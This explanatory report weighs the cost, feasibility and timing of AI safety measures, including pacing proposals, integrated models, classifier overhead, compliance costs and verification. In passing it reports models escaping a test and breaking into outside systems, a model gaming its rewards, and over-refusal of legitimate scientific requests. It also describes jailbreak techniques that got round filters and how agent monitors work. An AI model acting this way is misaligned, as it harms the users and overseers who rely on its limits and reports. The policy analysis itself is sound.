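# Forecasting the cost, feasibility and timing of AI safety measures: near-term technical assessment and long-run integrated models

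## What are the two ways of assessing a safety measure?

An AI safety measure is any technical, security, regulatory or pacing step that people take to reduce the chance of an AI failure or misuse, or the harm it causes. Examples include a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to grow a pathogen, a law that requires outside testing, and an agreement among companies to train their next models more slowly. Such measures take money or time, or make AI less useful, so the executives, regulators and legislators who decide on them want a forecast first, and they can use two kinds. A near-term technical assessment estimates, over months to a few years, what one specified measure will cost, whether anyone can build it and how long that will take. An integrated assessment model is a set of equations that links AI development with the economy, and in some versions with catastrophic risk,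 over years or decades. Economists use these models to work out how much safety is worth and when slowing AI development is worthwhile.

In July 2026, employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatures in one version and more than 1,300 by a later count. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, though they did not ask for a pause. They worried that companies were close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. In September, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of those companies, went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers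 must slow down, and that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if it was spent on making them behave as intended. Both the signatories and Amodei use "pacing" to mean deliberately controlling how fast the most capable systems develop. Anyone who takes the request seriously has to ask what pacing would cost, how it could be done, and by what date.

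### Cost, feasibility and timing

People often run these three together, and they call for different evidence.

Cost is everything someone gives up for the measure: money, computing power, staff time, delay, and any usefulness the AI system loses. Some of this appears in a company's accounts, but much of the cost of pacing does not, because it consists of benefits that arrive later. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a year of delay would harm patients who are waiting for those cures.

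A measure is technically feasible if engineers know how to make it work, organisationally feasible if a company or agency has the people and procedures to run it, and politically feasible if those with the power to adopt it will do so. A measure can be feasible in one sense but not another. Governments can already hold back a single model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline for several weeks because of export controls, and that OpenAI had to split the rollout of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after officials examined it. Slowing every leading developer at once, in several countries, is a much harder political problem.

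Timing depends mostly on lead time, which is how long it takes from the decision to adopt a measure until the measure works at the needed scale. Lead time matters only in relation to when the danger arrives. A safeguard that takes four years to install is of little use against a danger two years away, however cheap it is.

A proposal from late 2026 shows how much the three can differ. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would include a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors. Developers would have to wait, 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Technically this is about as easy as a measure gets, since a company only has to leave the model out of its own research for a while, though proving to outsiders that it has done so is harder. Yet Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14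 days, with the possibility of more later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A company that waits alone bears the whole competitive disadvantage, which is the pressure that the signatories of the July letter described. A law would make its competitors wait too, but Amodei conceded in September that "passing laws can take time" and urged companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

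Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how much the waiting period would delay AI progress. If every developer's incremental improvements were subject to a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027, which he calls a generous assumption, full automation of AI research would come about two months later in the median case, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. All of these are medians of wide distributions. Anthropic had also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. The group's model estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, a figure that Lifland thinks is slightly too low.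 The length of one company's postponement is clearly a poor measure of how much it delays the danger. The postponement may still have been worthwhile, since Anthropic said that it freed staff for security work and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

In the same exchange, Amodei combines the quantities in one phrase, calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" concerns what governments and companies could bring about, and "undesirable" concerns whether the benefits forgone and the risk of authoritarian states getting ahead outweigh the safety gained. Lifland disagrees on both. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. The underlying disagreement is about timing. Amodei thinks a year or two would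 help a great deal, while Lifland thinks getting the risk very low takes many years, more than the American lead over China allows without a deal.

### The climate origin of integrated assessment

The term "integrated assessment model" comes from climate economics. *Climate Change through the Lens of Macroeconomic Modeling* (Fernández-Villaverde, Gillingham and Scheidegger, 2024) traces the models back to the economist William Nordhaus in 1979 and describes their three connected blocks. In the economic block, production emits greenhouse gases. In the climate block, a simplified substitute for the large physical models turns emissions into warming. In the damage block, a "damage function" turns warming into lost output, which feeds back into the economy. Governments use the results to set emissions targets and to judge laws such as the US Inflation Reduction Act, according to the Kleinman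 Center for Energy Policy's *The Changing Landscape of IAMs and Opportunities for Improved Climate Policy*.

The best-known example is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which Nordhaus first built in 1992. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, sets out the 2016 version equation by equation. An imaginary planner for the whole world decides, period by period, how much to consume and what share μ of industrial emissions to cut. If the economy produces Y and the atmosphere has warmed by T degrees, what remains for consumption and investment is

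Y / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²) − θ₁ μ^θ₂ Y

The first term is output after climate damage, and π₁ and π₂ set how fast the damage grows with temperature. The second term is the cost of cutting emissions, where θ₁ sets the overall cost level and the exponent θ₂ makes the last cuts more expensive than the first. Cutting less leaves more to spend today but less later, after the warming. The planner picks the path with the highest total welfare over time. This calculation also gives the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of all the future damage caused by one more ton of emissions. The best carbon tax equals the social cost of carbon as long as the planner is cutting some but not all emissions.

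An engineering study of the same problem, by contrast, takes one technology, such as equipment that captures carbon dioxide at a cement works, and estimates its cost per ton, the obstacles to building it, and how many plants could be running in five years. The findings enter DICE, if at all, through θ₁, which Cai describes as the adjusted cost of a "backstop", a technology that could replace the emitting ones altogether. DICE takes θ₁ as an input, so it reduces the whole state of an industry to a single number that follows a set path. This is reasonable for working out the carbon tax for the century, but useless to someone deciding whether to fund a capture plant.

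Critics of the models have mostly focused on the other inputs. In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck argued that the results depend so heavily on assumed parameters and functional forms that they are nearly worthless for policy. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, who report this criticism, think a decade of better data and computing has weakened it. Some of the choices still matter a great deal. Cai cites Martin Weitzman's proposal to change the damage function so that six degrees of warming would destroy half of output, because the original gave implausibly small losses at high temperatures. This change alone makes the social cost of carbon significantly higher.

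Economists who apply integrated models to AI replace the climate component with one for AI capability and, in some versions, the damage function with a chance of catastrophe. Climate economists can test a simplified climate component against detailed physical models, but there is no comparable benchmark for how likely an AI system of a given capability is to cause a disaster.

### Hazard, discounting and the value of a life

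A hazard rate is the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. It is more useful than a single overall probability because it can change over time. More capable AI systems may raise it, and a safety measure may lower it. To turn hazard rates into a probability, a modeller adds them up over the period to get the cumulative hazard H, then computes 1 − e^(−H). For example, if the hazard were 2 percent a year for ten years, H would be 0.2 and the probability of a catastrophe within the decade would be about 18.1 percent. This is less than 20 percent because the hazard in later years applies only if no catastrophe has happened earlier. The gap widens as the hazard grows, so at 10 percent a year for ten years, H is 1 but the probability is 63 percent.

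Climate economists already use this form for tipping points, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Cai describes an extension of DICE in which the chance of tipping in a given period is 1 − e^(−λx), where x is the number of degrees by which warming exceeds a safe threshold and λ is the hazard parameter. Before the tipping point, the social cost of carbon is significantly higher than in ordinary DICE, because cutting emissions now also prevents or delays the disaster. After tipping, it drops immediately because there is nothing left to prevent. With five interacting tipping risks, the initial social cost of carbon rises nearly eightfold. That figure is specific to the climate model, but the reasoning that a chance of irreversible loss raises the value of prevention today also applies to AI.

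Discounting means counting a benefit or a loss for less the later it comes. DICE multiplies welfare by about 0.985 for each year of delay, whereas Nicholas Stern, in his 2007 review of climate economics, argued on ethical grounds for 0.999. Over a century, the first factor reduces a unit of welfare to 22 percent of its value and the second to 90 percent. Discounting money must also account for growth, because an extra dollar means less to people who are already richer. Economists use the Ramsey rule, under which the discount rate equals the rate of impatience plus the product of the growth rate of consumption per person and a number for how quickly extra money loses its value. DICE sets impatience at 1.5 percent and that number at 1.45, so growth of 2 percent a year gives a discount rate of 4.4 percent. If AI raised growth to 10 percent, the rate would be 16 percent, so a forecast of fast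 AI growth also makes later consumption count for much less. Specialists disagree about the right rate. In a survey that Cai cites, their median answer was 2 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.62 percentage points.

The value of a statistical life is the amount policymakers count for each expected death avoided, about 10 million dollars in the United States. It reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks, not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay 100 dollars to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one death on average. For a risk to the whole population, a 1-in-10,000 reduction in the chance that all of the roughly 340 million Americans die would avoid 34,000 expected deaths, valued at 340 billion dollars. However, a figure based on small everyday risks may not hold for the death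 of a whole population.

### One measure, two assessments: a reporting device on AI chips

Suppose that governments agree to limit the training of the most capable models. They will want verification, a way to check from outside that a developer or a country keeps to the limit. One proposal is a device on AI chips that records how they are used, for instance how many work together on one job and for how long, and reports this to an inspector. An engineer making a near-term technical assessment would want answers to questions like these:

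- What does the device add to the price of a chip, and does it slow the chip down?
- Can the owner disable it or feed it false readings?
- Will it work on chips already in data centres, or only on new ones?
- Who receives the reports, and would chip makers and their customers accept that?
- How many years pass before enough of the world's chips carry it?

Verification technologies still need development, judging by the 23 recommendations that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made in response to the July letter. These include a consortium to prototype the technologies, hardware testbeds, prize competitions and the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. The politics may be further along than the engineering. Amodei now backs three bills, including one on chip security, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

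A cheap, tamper-proof chip that sends its reports on time can help prevent a catastrophe only if someone acts on them. Even a complete engineering study would not estimate how much safer that action makes the world, or how much economic growth the world gives up when a limit on training holds.

An economist would start from those terms. An integrated assessment model represents the device as a lower hazard rate, or as a limit on AI development that developers obey, and leaves out its circuits and the possibility that its owner might tamper with it. The economist then compares the deaths and losses avoided with the output forgone. If the device cuts the invented hazard above from 2 percent a year to 1 percent and works from the first day, the probability of catastrophe over ten years falls from 18.1 to 9.5 percent. If installing it takes three years, H is three years at 2 percent plus seven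 at 1 percent, or 0.13, and the probability is 12.2 percent. An economist who left out the lead time would overstate the benefit by about 45 percent.

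## How is the cost of a safety measure estimated?

Weighing a safety measure against the losses it prevents requires an estimate of its cost, which analysts make in one of three ways. They measure how much a safeguard burdens a running AI system, add up the staff time and fees a rule would require, or look at what a developer gave up when it stopped work for safety reasons. The estimates range from less than a tenth of a percent to "great cost", and much of the difference comes from what each analyst counts and what they divide it by.

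### Measuring the overhead of a safeguard

Overhead is the extra computing, delay or lost usefulness that a safeguard adds to an AI system. Some of the most detailed public figures are for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a family of filters designed to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse. A classifier here is a second AI model, usually a smaller one, that checks what users type and what the main model replies, and blocks anything that looks like help with, say, a chemical weapon.

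Engineers calculate the computing overhead by dividing the computing that the classifiers use by the computing that the main model uses on the same traffic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, reported an overhead of 23.7 percent, so a company that spends $100 on computing its answers would spend another $23.70 on screening them. In automated tests, the model refused more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14 percent without them. This version was already an improvement on a prototype that had withstood thousands of hours of human attack but, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing.

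The percentage a filter adds to the cost of running a model depends on the filter's size relative to the model's. Researchers at Anthropic estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to screen for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25 percent. With a more expensive model, the same filter would cost as much to run but add a smaller percentage.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found ways around the original design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question across computer code, or have the model answer in riddles that looked harmless when read without the question. The team responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads each reply together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but used 50 percent more computing than the old system, so the team then looked for ways to reduce the computing.

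One saving came from a cascade, in which a cheap classifier reads every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, about 10 percent of traffic, to an expensive classifier. If the expensive classifier costs 1 unit per exchange and the cheap one costs 1/3 unit, the average cost per exchange is 1/3 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.43 units. Newer models and better engineering also reduced the cost. Even without the cascade, the updated expensive classifier cost a third as much as its predecessor.

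A probe, which is a simple calculation on numbers the main model already produces, reduced the computation further. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the team calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5 percent of it to a separate classifier.

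| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system therefore uses about a twenty-ninth, or 3.5 percent, of the computing the last generation used. If the last generation used 23.7 percent as much computing as the main model, the final system uses about 0.8 percent as much, which is close to the "roughly 1%" that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. The match is only approximate because the systems in the table guarded different models.

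In the like-for-like comparison above, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073 to 0.050 percent, and the two intermediate systems refused less often than the final one. Anthropic describes a larger drop of 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but those two figures measure different things. The 0.38 is the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues found in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, while the 0.05 is the share of a month's real traffic that the new system flagged. The safety gain is also uncertain, because the last three vulnerability rates are based on only two, five and one discovered attacks. The fall in computing cost is much better established than the fall in refusals or the safety gain.

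An average refusal rate also doesn't show whether some users are refused more often than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. One refusal in 2,000 requests is barely noticeable when spread across all users, but it matters more if most of the refusals affect biologists and chemists doing legitimate work.

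Delay is also part of overhead, and operators can lower computing costs by accepting more of it. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured a small model of the kind that companies use to screen prompts, running on a current NVIDIA chip. With one user, the chip produced a token every 2.15 milliseconds and used 994 millijoules per token. With sixteen users, the energy per token fell to 347 millijoules, but each user waited about three times as long. Manohararajah and Thangarasa are promoting their own chip, which no factory has yet made, but these figures come from tests on existing hardware. A company that reports a low computing overhead without the response time may have lowered the overhead by making users wait longer.

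Monitoring AI agents, which act on computer systems as well as answering questions, can cost far more than screening a chatbot. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the computing being monitored. Detectors check every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and its whole sequence of actions for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access. The 20 percent does not include the time of staff, whom OpenAI expects to respond to the most serious alerts within 30 minutes.

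The 20 percent figure applies only to the monitored work. If OpenAI monitored 30 percent of its model use, the overhead across all use would be 6 percent, but the company did not disclose the share. It said the overhead varies widely between training and evaluation tasks. The difference between 1 and 20 percent therefore reflects the much broader scope of the monitoring at least as much as any difference in efficiency.

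Lost capability is harder to express as a number. Astra is the first model OpenAI has designated as having critical cyber capabilities, meaning it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the model's safety checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. It says the checks would cause more friction at launch than the company ultimately wants, but gives no rate for these interruptions. Halting an agent hours into a task presumably loses the user more work than refusing a single question, so an estimate would need to measure the work lost as well as the interruption rate.

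### Adding up the cost of a rule

A regulator who is drafting a rule usually has no running system to measure. Analysts instead list the tasks that the rule would create, estimate the hours for each and multiply by wages. They add outside fees and any computing, then often divide the total by what the developer invests in the model:

compliance share = (staff × time × salary + fees + documentation + computing) / investment in the model

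The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is an early example. It estimates the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft AI Act, which The Future Society considered the most demanding proposal under negotiation. The estimates cover models of several sizes, measured by the number of arithmetic operations in training. The Future Society is a nonprofit that was arguing for stricter rules on powerful models during the negotiations.

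For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, The Future Society assumed five extra staff for three months. Three were legal and operations officers, each paid 200,000 euros a year, and two were specialist testers, each paid about 425,000, the highest relevant salary it found. Over three months, the officers would cost 150,000 euros and the testers about 212,500. It added a fee for outside evaluation and a flat sum for technical documentation and a quality management system.

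| Item (euros) | Model with 10²⁴ operations | Model with 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | 362,500 | 644,042 |
| Outside evaluation | 101,162 | 410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | 360,000 | 360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | 823,662 | 1,414,243 |
| Investment in the model | 60.7 million | 1,992.5 million |

Dividing the compliance cost of 823,662 by the investment of 60.7 million gives 1.36 percent. Getting The Future Society's published figure of 1.34 percent requires adding the compliance cost to the investment before dividing. The share for the larger model is 0.07 percent, so the published range is 0.07 to 1.34 percent.

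Most of that range comes from the denominator, the total investment. Between the smaller and the larger model, the compliance cost rises by a factor of 1.7 while the investment rises by a factor of 33. The investment includes the full purchase price of the chips, although a developer can reuse them for other models or rent them. It also includes 41.4 million euros for a year of labour. The Future Society based this figure on half of OpenAI's 2022 staff costs and applied it to every model regardless of size. If a developer spent only 10 million euros on labour, the same compliance work on the smaller model would cost about 2.7 percent of the investment.

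The numerator is also open to question. The Future Society counted only the work that Article 28b would add to developers' existing testing, which is the right comparison for judging a new rule but understates the full cost of safety. Its figure for internal evaluation covers only salaries, not the computing that the tests would use. Because the estimate is for a 2023 draft, it is evidence of how people priced that proposal and cannot be used as the cost of the rules that followed.

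*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the EU's code of practice and the laws of California, New York and Illinois all require developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a summary of it, assess the risks of their models and take steps to reduce them. A developer covered by all four regimes can reuse much of this work, so adding up four separate estimates would count some of it more than once. Differences between the regimes also affect the cost. The EU covers more models and a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, so it requires more evaluations. Illinois requires an outside audit, whereas California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used one.

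The price of that audit depends heavily on what the auditor does. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. The third and fourth are not feasible yet, but at the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The Future Society's figure of 101,162 euros assumed a mature market with routine procedures, similar to a product inspection, so it does not represent the fee for a company-wide audit with access to training records and staff interviews.

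The number of hours is the other weak input. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compared official estimates for three rules with answers from language models. Two are Californian rules for businesses that process personal data. One requires a risk assessment, and the other lets consumers opt out of automated decisions. The third was a federal proposal to make developers of advanced models report to the Commerce Department every quarter. Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours.

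| First-year hours per company | Official estimate | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessment | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |
| Federal reporting by AI developers | 333 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) | 280 |

Rinehart concludes that officials systematically underestimate the burden. The first-year figures only partly support this, since some of ChatGPT's estimates are lower than the official ones. The models' estimates exceed the official ones more consistently for later years. California's officials estimated 18 to 36 hours a year for updating a risk assessment, compared with 40 to 150 from ChatGPT and 150 to 240 from the other two models. But the models have never done this work, so their answers are guesses, and Rinehart had no record of actual hours to check them against. Agreement among the models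 is also weak evidence, because they were trained on much of the same text. Past regulatory estimates with known outcomes would provide a better test.

California's economists priced the 120 hours at a blended wage of 56.40 dollars an hour, or 6,768 dollars per business. Rinehart points out that a small business may have to hire a consultant at about 148 dollars an hour, which raises the cost of the same 120 hours to 17,760 dollars.

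His ten-year totals are less reliable. He uses the official figures to estimate that the risk-assessment rule would cost 4 to 7 billion dollars over ten years. Those figures are 207 million dollars in the first year and 31 to 62 million in each later year, which add up to roughly 490 to 770 million before discounting, so the published totals appear to be about ten times too high.

### Reading the cost from a stoppage

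In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work for safety reasons. This gave outsiders rare evidence of what developers gave up.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did so after its models escaped a controlled test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. Smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

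OpenAI wrote in August that meeting the new security standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar amount, count of idle chips or number of days lost. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted early that month that the pause in Astra's development could delay its release. OpenAI later confirmed that it had delayed parts of both the development and the release, but did not say by how long.

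Anthropic's stoppages were more varied. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists several, some of them months older than the July incidents:

- In February, the company threw away three days of reinforcement learning on one model after it found the model gaming its rewards.
- In April, it froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn, for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. Staff flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems and put them back only once fixed.
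- From early April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer.
- After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, it halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly halted its own, and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

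The reassignment of engineers began about four months before Anthropic disclosed the incidents, so its cost belongs to a general effort to improve security. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the reassignment alongside the pauses that followed the incidents, so a reader could easily mistake it for part of the same response.

Anthropic gave no sum of money either, but an outsider can try to estimate one for the engineers. If the 150 engineers spent three months on the new work and each cost the company $400,000 a year (an assumed figure), their pay for the period came to $15 million. But the company would have paid them anyway, so its actual loss was the value of the features they would have built, minus the value of the security work they did. Both values could be far from $15 million. Some of the security work might also have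 been necessary later, in which case the company only paid for it earlier.

The same problem affects any estimate of what a training pause costs. During a pause, the chips can run something else, and researchers can fix faulty environments or analyse earlier results. The cost to the company is therefore the fall in the value of everything it produces. A two-week pause in one stage of training may delay a release by more or less than two weeks, depending on whether the rest of the project has to wait for it. The cost of the three days discarded in February would be the easiest to measure, because Anthropic had already paid for the computing and had to repeat the work, but it did not disclose what a day of the run cost.

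Despite these gaps, the stoppages offer evidence of how much disruption a company will accept, which a list of staff hours does not. Both companies accepted weeks of disruption to parts of their most important work, which suggests that they found it acceptable once the danger was plain. Both were responding to emergencies with little preparation. A company that planned a pause could schedule other work for its staff and chips, and would probably lose less.

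### Why the estimates disagree

The percentages from the first two methods can't be compared directly because they are shares of different amounts. The compliance share of 1.34 percent is a largely one-off cost divided by the investment in a model, while a classifier overhead of 1 percent is a running cost that grows with the number of questions users ask. If the developer in The Future Society's example invested 60.7 million euros in a model and then spent 200 million a year on computing answers, compliance would cost about 0.8 million once. The 2026 classifiers would cost more despite their lower percentage, at 2 million for every year the model is in use, and the 2025 version would cost 47.4 million a year.

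Overhead figures also leave out the fixed cost of developing the safeguard. For the 2025 classifiers, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered rewards of up to $15,000. Later researchers ran another 1,700 hours of attacks on the final 2026 system. Anthropic can spread this expense over a very large number of conversations, but a small developer that had to build its own filter could not. The 1 percent figure would therefore mislead a regulator who wanted to require such filters from every developer.

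The average cost of a measure also differs from its marginal cost, which is the cost of doing a little more. Once a developer runs a probe on all its traffic, watching for one more kind of misuse may take almost no extra computing, but catching the last few attacks may mean refusing many more harmless requests. The cost of a pause doesn't rise in proportion to its length either. In the first weeks, staff have a backlog of security work, but after several months they may run out of useful tasks while competitors keep moving ahead. OpenAI has not published what its two weeks cost, and multiplying that figure by 26 would not give the cost of the year of slower development that Amodei proposes.

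All three methods start from the developer's own costs, so they can miss costs that fall on others. Even the refusal rate that Anthropic reports counts blocked requests but not the value of the work that users lost. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a legal paper, separates the direct cost of compliance from opportunity costs, such as products that never reach the market, and from strategic costs, such as losing a national lead in AI. It cites a working paper on the effects of the EU's data protection law. That paper found that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared and that the benefit to consumers from apps fell by about a third. An estimate based on the hours that surviving companies spent on paperwork would have left out these losses.

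The social cost can also be lower than the private one. When one developer pauses alone, some of its customers move to a competitor. The developer loses that revenue, but the competitor gains it and the customers still get a similar service. If all developers pause together, each loses less business to the others, but customers wait longer for better models because no competitor offers them. The cost to a company of pausing alone is therefore weak evidence of the cost to society of a coordinated slowdown, and estimating that cost requires a model of what customers would have gained.

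Estimates also go out of date, and AI itself may speed this up. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that future AI systems will do much of the work that rules require, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, monitoring for incidents and filing reports. The paper, written by two people who generally disagree about how much regulation AI needs, suggests that some rules could wait until AI has made compliance cheap. It relies on forecasts of what AI agents will be able to do and does not measure how much compliance costs have fallen so far. In The Future Society's example, if AI cut the cost of internal evaluation and documentation by 80 percent, an illustrative assumption, the total would fall from 823,662 to about 246,000 euros, or from 1.34 to 0.4 percent of the investment.

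Automation would not reduce some costs. The paper's examples include guarding a data centre and making a developer wait six months before distributing a model. Automation can't shorten a fixed waiting period, which limits how far the argument applies to pacing, where the purpose is to delay. The 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's proposal would last just as long even if AI did all the paperwork.

Human judgement can be a bottleneck too. Anthropic reports that by spring 2026 its teams were producing training environments faster than its review system could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but this created more work for the people who had to decide each case, and problems arose faster than staff could fix them. Some reviewers wrongly dismissed flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

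## How do assessors judge whether a measure can be built, and how soon?

When assessors estimate a measure's cost, they assume that someone can supply it, which is often untrue of measures to pace AI development. Governments that agreed to limit AI training would need tools to check each other's compliance, and engineers have built only some of these tools. Assessors therefore grade how developed each tool is and estimate how many years it will take to finish, relying mostly on published designs and interviews with experts.

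### Readiness scales

Assessors usually start with the technology readiness level (TRL), a nine-level scale that NASA introduced. It runs from level 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to level 9, where the system has been proven in operation. The levels in between depend mainly on where the technology has been demonstrated. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) describes a version for AI from the European Commission's AI Watch project, in which levels 1 to 4 cover the laboratory, 5 and 6 cover realistic or simulated conditions, and 7 to 9 cover the setting where people will use the system.

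Engineers who apply such scales to machine learning give a system the level of its least mature essential part. For example, a chip can prove its location by answering timed signals from servers around the world. Timing the signals is easy, but the method fails if the chip's owner can extract the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers, so the system is only as ready as the protection of that key.

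The technology readiness level (TRL) scale suits AI less well than it suits rockets. An AI system that works in the laboratory may degrade unpredictably on new data, and a high level for a narrow task doesn't carry over to a broader one. Vasquez and colleagues cite defence researchers who added minimum standards for areas such as governance, data and staff. On the resulting scale, some commercially mature systems at TRL 9 scored as low as level 1.

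Readiness levels also show the order of development stages but not how long each one takes. Moving from level 3 to level 4 may take months for one technology and a decade for another, so assessors who need a lead time have to estimate it separately.

### Grades and years for verification

Some of the most explicit lead times in AI safety are for verification. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) graded the feasibility of dozens of ways countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance. "High" means they know of no major technical hurdle. "Medium" means some invention is needed, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. "Low" means the project is very difficult technically or is politically intractable.

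Next to each grade stands an estimate of the time needed to design the mechanism and put it into use.

| Mechanism | Grade | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of AI chips, their owners and locations | High | under 1 year |
| Limits on network links between groups of chips | High | 1–2 years |
| Locating chips by timing their replies to servers | High | 2–4 years |
| Re-running samples of a declared training run to check it | Medium | 1–5 years |
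| A data centre that both sides trust, for running such checks | Medium | 1–6 years |
| A secure processor attached to each AI chip | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Software that blocks the operations used in training | Low | 2–15 years |

The estimated years are closer to a best case than to a forecast, because Scher and Thiergart assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 throughout. Many of the mechanisms would take thousands of people to install, and they assume that this part is easy. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and their estimates quick and preliminary, and have low confidence in most of the estimates.

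The grade and the time measure different things, so a policymaker who started with the "High" grades would miss some of the quickest options. Locating chips by timing gets a "High" but could take four years, because existing chips may not protect their keys well enough and owners would then have to replace the chips. Sending inspectors to read a developer's code gets only a "Medium" but could start within one to two years. Detecting training by the number of chips working on one job would take less than a year, but it gets a "Low" because a government could disguise one large job as many small ones.

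The definition of "Medium" also gives a rough ceiling on research costs. If 200 experts each cost $400,000 a year, the figure assumed above for Anthropic's engineers, a year of their work would cost $80 million. Companies are on course to spend close to $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so research money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The $80 million excludes manufacturing and installation, which could cost far more.

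The limit on network links illustrates the reasoning behind a "High" grade. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to constantly exchange the numbers they compute. Answering users' questions (inference) takes only a few dozen to a few hundred connected chips, and only text has to leave the group. Scher and Thiergart imagine groups of 128 Nvidia H100 chips, with fast links inside each group and a link to the outside that carries 125 kilobytes (one million bits) per second. At about 17 bits per token, that link could carry nearly 59,000 tokens a second.

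Now suppose the owner secretly trains one enormous model across all the groups. For every token, one group must pass about 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each to the next, or 80,000 bits. At 1,000,000 bits a second, the same link carries 1,000,000 / 80,000 = 12.5 tokens a second. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model at about 2.6 million tokens a second. Even if the owner sent the data a hundred times more efficiently, training would still be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's.

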